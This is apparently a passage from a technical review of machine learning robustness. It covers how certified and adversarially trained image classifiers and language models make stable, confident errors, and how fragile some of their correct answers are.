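A certificate for the 4.6 cm rod would correctly guarantee the answer "short" for every length between 3.2 and 6.0 cm. But rods of 5.0 cm or more are long, so that answer is wrong for more than a third of the interval. The error at 5.1 cm has three times the robust radius of the correct answer at 6.3 cm.

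In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed that the same thing happens with MNIST digits. They used a program to make 100 test digits look more like digits of another class, while limiting the size of the change. One of the researchers also altered 50 by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. The table gives the share of altered digits to which at least 70% of viewers gave the same new label.

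| Allowed change (pixel values run from 0 to 1) | Altered by program | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| A few pixels by any amount (about 26 of 784 in successful cases) | 55% | – |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The first two figures in the program column are somewhat uncertain. The 2019 paper, which first reported this experiment, gives them as 55% and 21% in a table but as 48 and 14 digits out of 100 in its text.

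The researchers then tested a certified classifier. Its developers had proved that it gives the correct test label for at least 87% of MNIST digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 digits that the program had altered by up to 0.4, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. A classifier that never changed its answer would get roughly the same results, since people gave new labels to 37% and 88% of these digits. The proof was correct about the classifier's answers, but its accuracy figure assumed that the true labels stayed the same.

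Other defences had similar problems. The next table compares three classifiers when each pixel can change by up to 0.3. The middle column shows the usual robust accuracy. The last column uses only digits for which the label people most often gave had changed.

| Classifier | Correct under attack | Agreed with people about the new class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0% | 33% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% |
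| Adversarially trained network | 92% | 0% |

Binary-ABS turns every pixel either black or white before classifying the digit. This makes it stable, because changing a black pixel to dark grey has no effect. But people can see a dark grey stroke on a black background, and the stroke may turn a 1 into a 4.

The comparison with an ordinary network is weak evidence that the defences caused the problem, because it uses few digits and the result depends on which ordinary network the researchers chose. The ordinary network in the 2019 paper also agreed with people on none of these digits. Tramèr and colleagues ran a better test, in which they trained the same design repeatedly and varied only the size of the change used in adversarial training, from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained with larger changes agreed less often with people about the new class. Training with changes of 0.2 made networks too invariant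 to changes of 0.3 or more, even though it gave almost no protection against attacks of size 0.3.

### Features that are too robust

Tramèr and colleagues use an artificial task to explain how a classifier can be so stable and still do well on a test set. In this task, the true class $z$ is either −1 or 1. One feature, $x_1$, always equals $z/2$, so its sign gives the true class. Another, $x_2$, equals $z$ with probability $(1+1/k)/2$ and $-z$ otherwise. The remaining features are mostly noise.

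In the wider world, $k$ is large. If $k$ is 100, $x_2$ matches the true class only 50.5% of the time. But people who assemble datasets tend to leave out unusual examples, which can strengthen accidental patterns. Tramèr and colleagues model this by setting $k=1+\alpha$ in the dataset, for a small $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 0.02, $x_2$ matches the true class 99% of the time.

A classifier that outputs the sign of $x_2$ has an accuracy of at least $1-\alpha/2$ on the dataset, even if an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.99, because such a change cannot move $x_2$ from 1 or −1 past zero. However, a change of just over 0.5 to $x_1$ reverses the true class. An attacker can therefore always find an input that the classifier gets wrong within the region where its answer is guaranteed to stay the same.

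The classifier also makes stable errors without an attacker. If $k$ is 100 in the wider world, 49.5% of its answers there are wrong, and all of these errors are stable under changes of up to 0.99. The test set would not reveal the errors, because it has the same accidental pattern as the training set.

Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the number of bright pixels is such a feature in MNIST. It predicts the digit 8 fairly well in that dataset and withstands changes of 0.4 per pixel, but in general it is presumably a poor guide to whether a digit is an 8.

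### Was the perturbation size too large?

A fair criticism of the certified accuracy of 87% is that the researchers allowed changes that were too large. A change of 0.4 can turn a black pixel medium grey, so it is not surprising that people sometimes see a different digit. The size of these changes also limits what the MNIST results imply for colour photographs, where tests usually allow much smaller ones. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.03. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images.

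But a smaller limit does not remove the effect completely. Even networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained with changes below 0.1 agreed with people about the altered digits less often than an undefended network did.

No single limit suits every image either. In one photograph from the 2019 paper, an $\ell_2$ change of 23.2 replaced a tennis ball with a strawberry, while a change of 24.3 spread over the same photograph was almost invisible. A limit that allows the harmless change also allows the one that replaces the object. This problem arises in any dataset with small objects, because covering a small object changes few pixels. Jacobsen and colleagues also found that some pairs of digits were easier to turn into each other than other pairs.

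One solution would be to set the limit for each image at the distance to the nearest image with a different true class. A correct answer's certificate would then not cover inputs with a different true class. For the 4.6 cm rod, the limit would be 0.4 cm, so the certificate would cover lengths from 4.2 to 5.0 cm, for which "short" is right.

Testing within a fitted limit would not reveal an answer that was wrong from the start. The 5.1 cm rod is 0.1 cm from the true class change, so its fitted interval runs from 5.0 to 5.2 cm. The classifier outputs "short" throughout this interval, so its error is stable even though the perturbation size is exactly right. The test would also miss changes that are large overall but leave the true class the same, such as a slight brightening of the whole picture. The classifier may still be too sensitive to these.

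Finding the fitted distance also requires knowing where the true class changes, and a better distance measure does not remove this requirement. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a measure that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as classifying every image correctly. Anyone with such a measure could store one example of each class and correctly label every new image by giving it the label of the nearest example.

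Knowledge of the task can still help. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on rotated and shifted digits, because these changes should not affect the label. The networks then agreed with people more often about the altered digits, but those trained to withstand large pixel changes did worse than an undefended network.

### Certificates on wrong labels

The smoothing formula does not use the true label, so an image gets a large certified radius when the classifier gives nearly all its noisy copies the same wrong label.

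Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) showed in *Breaking certified defenses* that such images can look natural. They changed the pixel values of photographs by a large total amount, but in ways that are hard to notice, and produced images that had a wrong label and a certificate. In one ImageNet example, the wrongly labelled image had a certified radius of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for the original photograph. The table gives the average certified radii for smoothed classifiers.

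| Images | Noise $\sigma$ | Unaltered images | Altered images with wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the wrongly labelled images had larger radii than the genuine photographs at every noise level. A detector that used a large radius as evidence of a correct label would therefore tend to rate them above the photographs, although an unusually large radius might itself be suspicious. On ImageNet, the wrongly labelled images had slightly larger radii at the lowest noise level and clearly smaller ones at the other two. Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the possible wrong classes there to save computing time, so a wider search would probably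 have found larger radii.

These certificates were true, and the original photograph was outside the certified radius. It would be a mistake to infer from them that nobody had altered the image. *Position* criticises the common description of a certified radius as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, because this description assumes that the certified image is not already adversarial.

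*MRCert* (2026) studies certificates of robustness against patches that cover part of an image. It warns that if a classifier already mislabels the unpatched image, an attacker can make a patched version that also gets a wrong label and a certificate.

Ghiasi and colleagues chose their images to get large radii, so the averages do not describe ordinary mistakes. In Yan and Weng's tests, ordinary mistakes usually had smaller radii than correct answers.

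### High confidence far from the training data

A classifier's answer may also be stable because the input is unlike anything in the training set. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied networks that use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. They proved that a large class of these networks becomes almost completely confident as an input $x$ is multiplied by a larger and larger number $\alpha$.

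1. Each ReLU unit is either on or off. As long as none of them switches, the logits are linear functions of the input. The on-off patterns therefore divide the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region the logits follow one linear formula.
2. These regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one cannot enter it again. As $\alpha$ grows, $\alpha x$ can cross only finitely many regions and must eventually stay in one.
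3. In that last region, every logit changes at a constant rate as $\alpha$ increases. The logit with the highest rate eventually becomes the largest, and its lead over the others keeps growing.
4. Softmax turns this growing lead into a probability that approaches 1.

For example, suppose the logits of two classes in the last region are $0.5\alpha+1$ and $0.3\alpha+4$. The first class leads by $0.2\alpha-3$. The classes tie at $\alpha=15$, and the probability of the first rises to 95% at $\alpha=30$ and 99.9% at $\alpha=50$. The proof does not apply if the formula for the last region gives two classes identical weights, which is very unlikely in a trained network.

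The robust radius also grows. For almost every direction, the sides of the last region and any decision boundary inside it get farther away as $\alpha$ increases. The classifier's confidence and the stability of its answer therefore both increase, even though the input resembles the training data less and less. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant, only slows the rise in confidence.

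Pixel values have a fixed range, so images cannot be scaled up without limit and the theorem does not apply to them directly. Hein and colleagues therefore tested how much scaling the effect requires. They multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until a classifier was 99.9% confident. The median multiplier was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. After they clipped the pixel values to the normal range, more than 98% of the noise images still received a confidence above 95%.

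Classifiers were also highly confident on real photographs from the wrong dataset. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had an average confidence of 80% on pictures of house numbers, although none of its ten classes is a number. To reduce such errors, Hein and colleagues trained networks to give every class about the same probability on noise images and on the nearby images that the networks classified most confidently. This removed much of the false confidence on noise and lowered the average confidence on house numbers to 26%, without increasing the error rate on CIFAR-10. But the average confidence was still 76% on CIFAR-100's photographs of unfamiliar objects, which resemble CIFAR-10 images more closely.

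### Evidence from newer studies

Studies since 2025 have continued to find confident errors of this kind. *SPOOF* (2025) uses simple pixel operations to make images that fool standard ImageNet classifiers, and tests classifiers retrained with an extra class for such images.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated how widely images can vary while a network still confidently assigns them to one class. They generated many such images by adjusting random noise until the network's confidence in the chosen class passed 90%, then estimated the number of independent directions in which the images varied. If the variation is spread evenly over three directions, for example, the estimate is 3.

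The table compares these estimates with those for real photographs of one class. CLIP matches images to written descriptions, so the researchers required it to give a similarity score of at least 0.6. Real photographs typically score about 0.3 with simple descriptions.

| Network | Numbers per image | Images the network assigns to a class | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
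| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

Most of the generated images looked like noise to people. CLIP also matched equally varied images to a meaningless string of letters. For the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, a few of the generated horses, dogs and deer were recognisable, but most images were not.

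Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had less varied sets of confidently classified images. Training for stability may therefore reduce confident errors on noise, even though it can make a network too insensitive to small but meaningful changes to a real image. The estimates of variety are large for ordinary networks because each image began as random noise, and if a slight adjustment is enough to make a network confident, the finished images remain almost as varied as the noise. The estimates do not measure stability, because the search stopped once confidence passed the threshold, when an image could still be close to the decision boundary.

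*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) looked more directly at what adversarially trained networks are insensitive to, by searching for images that change a network's internal representation as much as possible while keeping a chosen unit's response the same. When the search changed the representation in deep layers, the images from adversarially trained networks were much harder for people and other networks to recognise. Ordinary networks showed the opposite trend. Adversarial training therefore does not seem to make a network's higher-level invariances more like those of people.

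*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) tested how stable wrong answers are. The researchers used a standard attack, with changes of up to 16/255 per pixel, to make a network output a chosen wrong label. They then applied the random image changes used in the network's training. Most of the attacked images kept the wrong label about 95% of the time. In another group, where the researchers attribute the attack's success largely to something other than changes in meaningful image features, the correct label returned about 86% of the time. Random changes can therefore expose some deliberately created errors and miss others in the same network.

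## Stable errors in language models

Like image classifiers, language models make stable errors, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia in every sample.

### Self-consistent errors

Tan and colleagues call a wrong greedy answer self-consistent if all 15 random samples have the same meaning, and inconsistent if at least one differs. They used science exam questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA. Llama 3.1 70B judged each answer against a reference answer, and the researchers left out refusals. They checked 300 of these judgements by hand and disagreed with one.

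Whether an error counts as self-consistent depends partly on the sampling temperature, which was 0.5. Suppose a model has two possible one-word answers and, at a temperature of 1, gives the wrong one a probability of 80%. A temperature of 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them to sum to one, which raises the wrong answer's probability to about 94%. The chance that all 15 samples give the wrong answer is then about 40%, compared with 3.5% at a temperature of 1. The model may therefore have given some self-consistent errors only a moderately high probability. Sampling at a higher temperature could expose these errors but would also make more correct answers look fragile.

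### How well detectors find them

For each model, Tan and colleagues built one test set that contained only self-consistent errors and another that contained only inconsistent ones. Both sets had the same number of errors and the same number of correct answers. The researchers then compared four kinds of detector:

- Semantic entropy uses ten samples, also drawn at a temperature of 0.5.
- Token probability is the average log probability of the tokens in the answer.
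- Self-assessment shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability of the reply "true".
- A probe is a small neural network that the researchers trained to predict correctness from the model's internal activations at the last token of the answer.

The middle columns of the table give the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ. The last column gives the range of the drop over eight tests, which covered four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, and Mistral 12B) on both sets of questions.

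| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors | Drop over eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.33 to 0.47 |
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Self-assessment | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.09 to 0.15 |
| Probe trained on the same set of questions | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.06 to 0.14 |
| Probe trained on the other set of questions | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.08 to 0.18 |

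Semantic entropy detects self-consistent errors poorly, partly because of how Tan and colleagues selected them. If 15 samples all agree, ten samples at the same temperature will nearly always agree too, so a self-consistent error gets an entropy of about 0. That can equal the entropy of a correct answer but almost never exceed it, which keeps the AUROC close to 0.5 or below. The selection also raised the AUROC of 0.88 for inconsistent errors, since each had at least one sample that disagreed.

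The drops in the other scores are more informative because those detectors do not measure agreement directly. Token probability is closely related to agreement, because 15 samples are more likely to agree when the answer has a high probability. Self-assessment and the probes are less closely tied to it, but they also did worse. The researchers trained the probes on equal numbers of the two kinds of error, so a shortage of examples does not explain the probes' results. Self-consistent errors seem harder than other errors to distinguish from correct answers using the model's activations, although an AUROC of 0.79 is still well above chance.

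A user who has already seen 15 samples agree needs to separate stable errors from stable correct answers. The AUROCs in the table do not measure exactly how well a detector would do this, because the correct answers in these tests evidently included fragile ones. For Mistral 12B on SciQ, semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.36, which is possible only if the correct answer had higher entropy than the error in at least 27% of the pairs compared.

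### Confident errors despite knowledge

A model may repeat an error because it never learned the right answer. It can also make confident errors on questions it could answer correctly, as Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) found in *HACK*. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on TriviaQA and on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google.

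1. To test knowledge, they gave the model three worked examples and the question, then collected one greedy answer and five samples at a temperature of 0.5. The model passed only if all six answers matched the reference exactly. The base models passed on about two thirds of the TriviaQA questions and one third of the Natural Questions.
2. They asked the same questions again with one worked example and a different introduction, such as a request for help or an instruction to be accurate. They used 56 introductions in all and kept the questions that the model now got wrong. In a test with ten of these introductions, the base models got 4% to 11% of the questions they had passed wrong.
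3. They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the next highest, and semantic entropy. To set the threshold for a "certain" answer, they took equal numbers of right and wrong answers and minimised the number of certain errors plus uncertain correct answers. They chose equal numbers because this gave a stricter threshold and so fewer certain errors.

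Between 9% and 43% of the errors from the second step were certain, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. For the base version of Mistral on Natural Questions, the figure was 40% by token probability and 20% by semantic entropy. These percentages cover only errors on questions that the model had passed.

To check the knowledge test, Simhi and colleagues tried to correct errors by changing the models' activations. They calculated the average difference between the activations for right and wrong answers, then added a multiple of it while the models were answering. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions the models had passed, but only 5% to 7% of those on questions they had failed all six times. Such a change cannot supply a fact that a model lacks, so the higher correction rate on passed questions supports the test.

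These errors are stable under repeated sampling but fragile under changes to the prompt. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt also asked for truthful answers. Comparing answers across several prompts could therefore expose some of these errors, but not all, because models made high-certainty errors on some questions under several kinds of prompt. When the researchers measured certainty by token probability on Natural Questions, the high-certainty errors from two groups of prompts overlapped by 26% to 41%, compared with 5% to 14% for random sets of errors of the same size.

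Some of the supposed errors may be correct answers that did not match the reference. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, gives six examples of errors made with certainty, and two of the answers look defensible. For the measure of the number of different species in an area, the model answered "species richness", which fits the question better than the reference answer, "biodiversity". When asked who played the mother in *Lost in Space*, the model named Molly Parker, who played the part in the remake, but the reference answer was June Lockhart, from the original series. In a manual check for *HACK*, the researchers found only one such case among 40 supposed errors, so the problem may be rare overall. But it may be more common among errors made with certainty, because an ambiguous question can easily produce a confident answer that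 differs from the reference.

### What causes stable errors

Tan and colleagues suggest that self-consistent errors may come from common misconceptions in the training text or from biases that arise during supervised training, but they test neither explanation.

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives direct experimental evidence that memorised associations can make errors confident. The researchers invented 20,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birth city and an employer. With probability $\rho$, a person's surname determined the attribute linked to it. Otherwise, the researchers drew that attribute at random. They trained small language models on text about half of these people and tested several error detectors, which used token probabilities, attention patterns or a probe. As $\rho$ increased, the detectors became much less accurate. The researchers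 changed only the strength of the association, so this is good evidence that the stronger association caused the decline.

When the associations were stronger, models trained to answer "I don't know" to questions about unfamiliar people did so less often and recalled fewer facts about familiar people. This effect was no weaker in models with 1 billion parameters than in those with 100 million.

Wang and colleagues use a simplified mathematical model to explain why confidence does not reveal these errors. In some regions of the input space, a pattern predicts the true label 99% of the time, while in the rest the labels are random. They study a method that fits every training example exactly and is related to very wide neural networks. Under certain conditions and with enough data, its output for a new input is close to 0 where the labels are random, indicating low confidence. In the regions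 with the pattern, the output is close to 0.98 or −0.98, depending on which label the pattern predicts, indicating high confidence. Of 1,000 new inputs in those regions, about 990 follow the pattern and ten do not. The method is about equally confident on all 1,000, so no confidence threshold can pick out the ten errors. The cow on the beach is an error of the same kind, because the colour of the ground nearly always predicts the correct label.

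The evidence from full-sized language models is only correlational. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models each SimpleQA question ten times. They measured how often the names in the question and in the most common answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. When the names appeared together more often, the ten answers agreed more and the models reported higher confidence. On the two smaller models, the detectors also did worse, and most were barely better than chance when the names appeared together most often. Names that often appear together may also differ from other names in other ways, such as how well known they are, so appearing together may not fully explain these results.

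If common misconceptions cause stable errors, models trained on similar text should share many of those errors. The evidence is mixed. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both wrong on 282 of 4,264 test items about finance, compared with about 45 expected if their errors were independent. However, two models can also fail together because a question is difficult, even if the training text contains no misconception. A more direct test would add a false claim to a model's training text and measure how often the model repeats it.

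Training that rewards guessing could also produce stable errors. Suppose a grader gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with a 20% chance of being right then earns 0.2 points on average. If every other answer is less likely to be right, a model earns the most by giving this one every time, even though it is probably wrong.

A comparison in *HACK* fits this explanation but does not establish it. About 20% of the errors from the base version of Mistral had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of those from the instruction-trained version had a probability of at least 0.9. Instruction training changes much more than the reward for guessing, and any of those changes could have raised these probabilities.

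Reasoning before answering can also make a model's wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, which leaves the weights unchanged. The tests used models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, five sets of mathematics and multiple-choice problems, and eight samples per problem. For each problem with at least two wrong answers, Althoubi calculated the probability that two wrong answers chosen at random would be the same. If four wrong answers are "12" and two are "15", for example, this probability is

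$$\frac{4\times3+2\times1}{6\times5}\approx0.47.$$

Reasoning raised the average probability in all ten comparisons, with a median increase of 0.13. Because reasoning also improves accuracy, the two modes make errors on different problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis using only problems on which both modes gave at least two wrong answers. The probability rose in all nine comparisons that had enough of these problems.

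Reasoning also made errors less common. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right averaged 37% without reasoning and 14% with it. When a reasoning model does fail, however, its samples may be more likely to agree on the same wrong answer.

### Whether larger models make fewer stable errors

Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine models released in 2024: five Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models with 1 to 70 billion. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their total.

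These counts do not show whether models of different sizes fail on the same questions. A larger model might correct some of a smaller model's self-consistent errors but consistently give the same wrong answer to each of several other questions on which the smaller model's answers varied. The total could then stay the same while many of the individual errors changed. Tracking each question across model sizes would show how often this happens.

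Other comparisons of model size have mixed results. Simhi and colleagues compared two Gemma 2 models from 2024, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, on questions that each model had previously answered correctly. The larger model's errors were about as certain as the smaller one's, or slightly more so. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih and colleagues tested six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The larger models were more accurate, and paraphrasing a question less often changed whether they answered correctly. But that measure also counts stable errors as consistent, so it cannot show whether such errors are rarer in larger models.

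Althoubi's results suggest that larger models do not always concentrate their errors more. Without reasoning, two wrong answers were less likely to match in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model than in the 8-billion-parameter one on all five sets of problems. With reasoning, this was true on three of the five. The estimates are imprecise, and the two models made errors on different problems, so this is weak evidence that size spreads errors out.

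These studies do not support the claim that scale alone will remove stable errors, but the evidence that larger models make more of them is limited to two model families and two sets of short factual questions.

### Stable errors in newer models

Two 2026 studies found that newer commercial models still make many stable errors, although neither compares a range of sizes from one model family. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 200 questions from each of four financial question sets. Three sets contain multiple-choice exam questions, and the fourth requires calculations from financial tables. The researchers altered each question in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing it, translating it or reordering the options. For each kind of change, they made three versions and scored how well the answers to those versions and the original agreed, from 0 to 1.

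Of the 2,014 wrong answers, 1,213 (60%) had an agreement score of at least 0.8. For 77.7% of those, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. Low agreement was still a useful warning, since 34% of the answers that scored below 0.8 were wrong, compared with 5.8% of the rest.

The 60% figure includes each question once for every kind of change, so it is not a share of separate questions. One kind of change, negation, reverses the question's meaning and so changes the right answer. A model that repeats its original answer after negation is too invariant, as an image classifier can be.

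Zhang and colleagues also report that the number of consistent errors hardly changes for thresholds between 0.6 and 1. This is weak evidence that the result is robust, because each score is calculated from only four answers. On a standard entropy scale, one answer that differs from the other three lowers the score from 1 to about 0.59, so any threshold between 0.6 and 1 selects almost the same cases.

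*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports a study in which 53 people drew 50 samples per question from several models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, agreement among GPT-4.1's samples was above 0.8 in 77% of the results, and 48% of those results were wrong. Shuffling the answer options reduced the accuracy of the most common answer from 50% to 29%, so some of the agreement came from a preference for certain option positions. Two limitations are that the participants were in a graduate course and that they did not record the exact model versions. A smaller, exploratory check of Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 found similar overconfidence, and models from different companies made confident errors on some of the same questions.

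## Correct answers that are fragile

A stability test can also fail by flagging answers that are right. With an ordinary image classifier, it may flag every one of them.

### When every answer is fragile

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, measured how far small changes can lower or raise a classifier's accuracy. For each test picture, they searched for a change of up to 8/255 per pixel value that would make the answer wrong, then for one within the same limit that would make it right. They call an altered picture a hypocritical example if the classifier mislabels the original picture but labels the altered one correctly.

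| Pictures and network | Right on original pictures | Right after harmful changes | Right after helpful changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 95.41% | 0.00% | 100.00% |
| House numbers (SVHN), ResNet-18 | 96.57% | 0.32% | 99.99% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 76.64% | 0.01% | 99.96% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 64.03% | 0.02% | 100.00% |

On CIFAR-10, small input changes could switch every answer between right and wrong. A test that flags any answer with a robust radius below 8/255 would therefore flag all of them. About 4.6% of the flagged answers would be wrong, which is the network's error rate, so the flag would not help identify which answers are wrong.

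Some correct answers survive small changes to the input. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) attacked an ordinary MNIST digit classifier with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, and it still got 86% of the digits right.

Even when every answer is fragile at the usual threshold, the relative size of the radius can be informative, as it was in Yan and Weng's ordinary network. A useful threshold for such a network must be far below 8/255.

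A small change to a picture can correct a network's answer even when the network has not come close to learning to recognise the object. Tao and colleagues also trained a network on CIFAR-10 pictures with random labels. It got about 10% of the test pictures right, no better than guessing, but 100% after small changes to the pictures designed to help it. Because such changes can hide a poor model's mistakes, evaluators need test data from a source they can trust.

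### Patterns that predict the class but change easily

A network's correct answers may be fragile because they depend on patterns that predict the class but that a small change to the input can reverse. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) calls these patterns non-robust features.

In their definition, a feature is any number $f(x)$ computed from the picture $x$, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. There are two classes, $y=1$ and $y=-1$. A feature is useful if the average of $y\,f(x)$ is above zero, which means that it tends to have the same sign as the class. It is robust if the average stays above zero when an attacker chooses the worst allowed change $\delta$ for each picture:

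$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\right]>0.$$

Suppose a feature scores +1 when it matches a picture's class and −1 when it doesn't. One feature matches in 90% of pictures, so its average score is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but a tiny change to the picture can always reverse it, so its worst-case average is −1. Another feature matches in only 80% of pictures, but no allowed change affects it, so its average is 0.6 even under attack. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it favours the first feature.

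Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real pictures contain useful features of the fragile kind.

1. They took each training picture, chose a target class, and made a small change that caused an ordinary network to output that class.
2. They gave the altered picture the target class as its new label. To a person, the picture still showed a dog, for example, but its label was now "cat".
3. They trained a new network on the relabelled pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

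In one version, they chose the target at random. In the other, each class had a fixed target, so every dog image might be labeled "cat". The table gives the new networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of the ImageNet classes.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
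| Altered, fixed target for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The network trained on the fixed-target version was right 43.7% of the time on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%. If it had learned the visible shapes, it would have labeled ordinary dogs "cat" and gotten almost everything wrong. It must have learned from the small changes, and what it learned also applied to ordinary pictures. In the random-target version, visible features may have helped slightly, because an attack can alter them a little too. They cannot explain the fixed-target result, because there they pointed to the wrong class.

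The researchers also tried to remove the fragile patterns from the training pictures. Starting from an unrelated picture, they adjusted the pixels until an adversarially trained network had nearly the same internal activations as it had for the original training picture. Ordinary training on these rebuilt pictures produced a network with good accuracy even under attack. Pictures rebuilt from an ordinary network's activations produced a network that was accurate but had almost no robustness. Fragility therefore depends on the patterns in the training pictures as well as on the training method.

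This explanation does not cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that do not use non-robust features. A network trained on those does not learn to classify ordinary pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls these adversarial bugs and describes them as blind spots of a particular set of network weights. A correct answer that is fragile because of a bug may not be fragile in another network.

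Non-robust features also differ in how they relate to the object. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) separates small patterns that occur together with meaningful, robust features from patterns that are accidents of the dataset. Suppose a network recognises a cat by a faint texture in its fur. A tiny change could alter the answer, but the texture would probably also identify cats in photographs from another source. If the network instead uses a faint trace left by the camera that took most of the cat photographs, its answers may be right on the test set and wrong elsewhere. Fragility alone does not distinguish these cases. In Tramèr and colleagues' artificial task, by contrast, the accidental pattern was very hard to change.

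### Whether accuracy requires fragility

If a network's accuracy depends partly on fragile patterns, removing them may reduce it. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that this conflict is unavoidable in a simple setting. In that setting, one feature usually matches the class, while many others are each only weakly related to it but together predict it very well.

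An invented example has the same structure. The strong feature equals the class, 1 or −1, 95% of the time. Each of 100 weak features equals 0.3 times the class plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each weak feature has the right sign only 62% of the time, but their average has the right sign 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.6 can make the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. A classifier that uses their average then falls from 99.9% accuracy to 0.1%, so nearly all its correct answers are fragile. A classifier that uses only the strong feature stays at 95%, because a shift of 0.6 cannot move 1 or −1 past zero.

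*Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) describes this trade-off as a popular view and cites work in which more accurate models tended to be less robust. It also covers the opposing view of Yang and colleagues, who argue that the classes in real image datasets are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust, whereas the classes in Tsipras and colleagues' example overlap. The table gives the smallest distances Yang and colleagues found between pictures of different classes, measured by the largest difference in any pixel value. For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, they left out a few duplicate or very noisy pictures.

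| Dataset | A test and a training picture | Two training pictures | Usual attack size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

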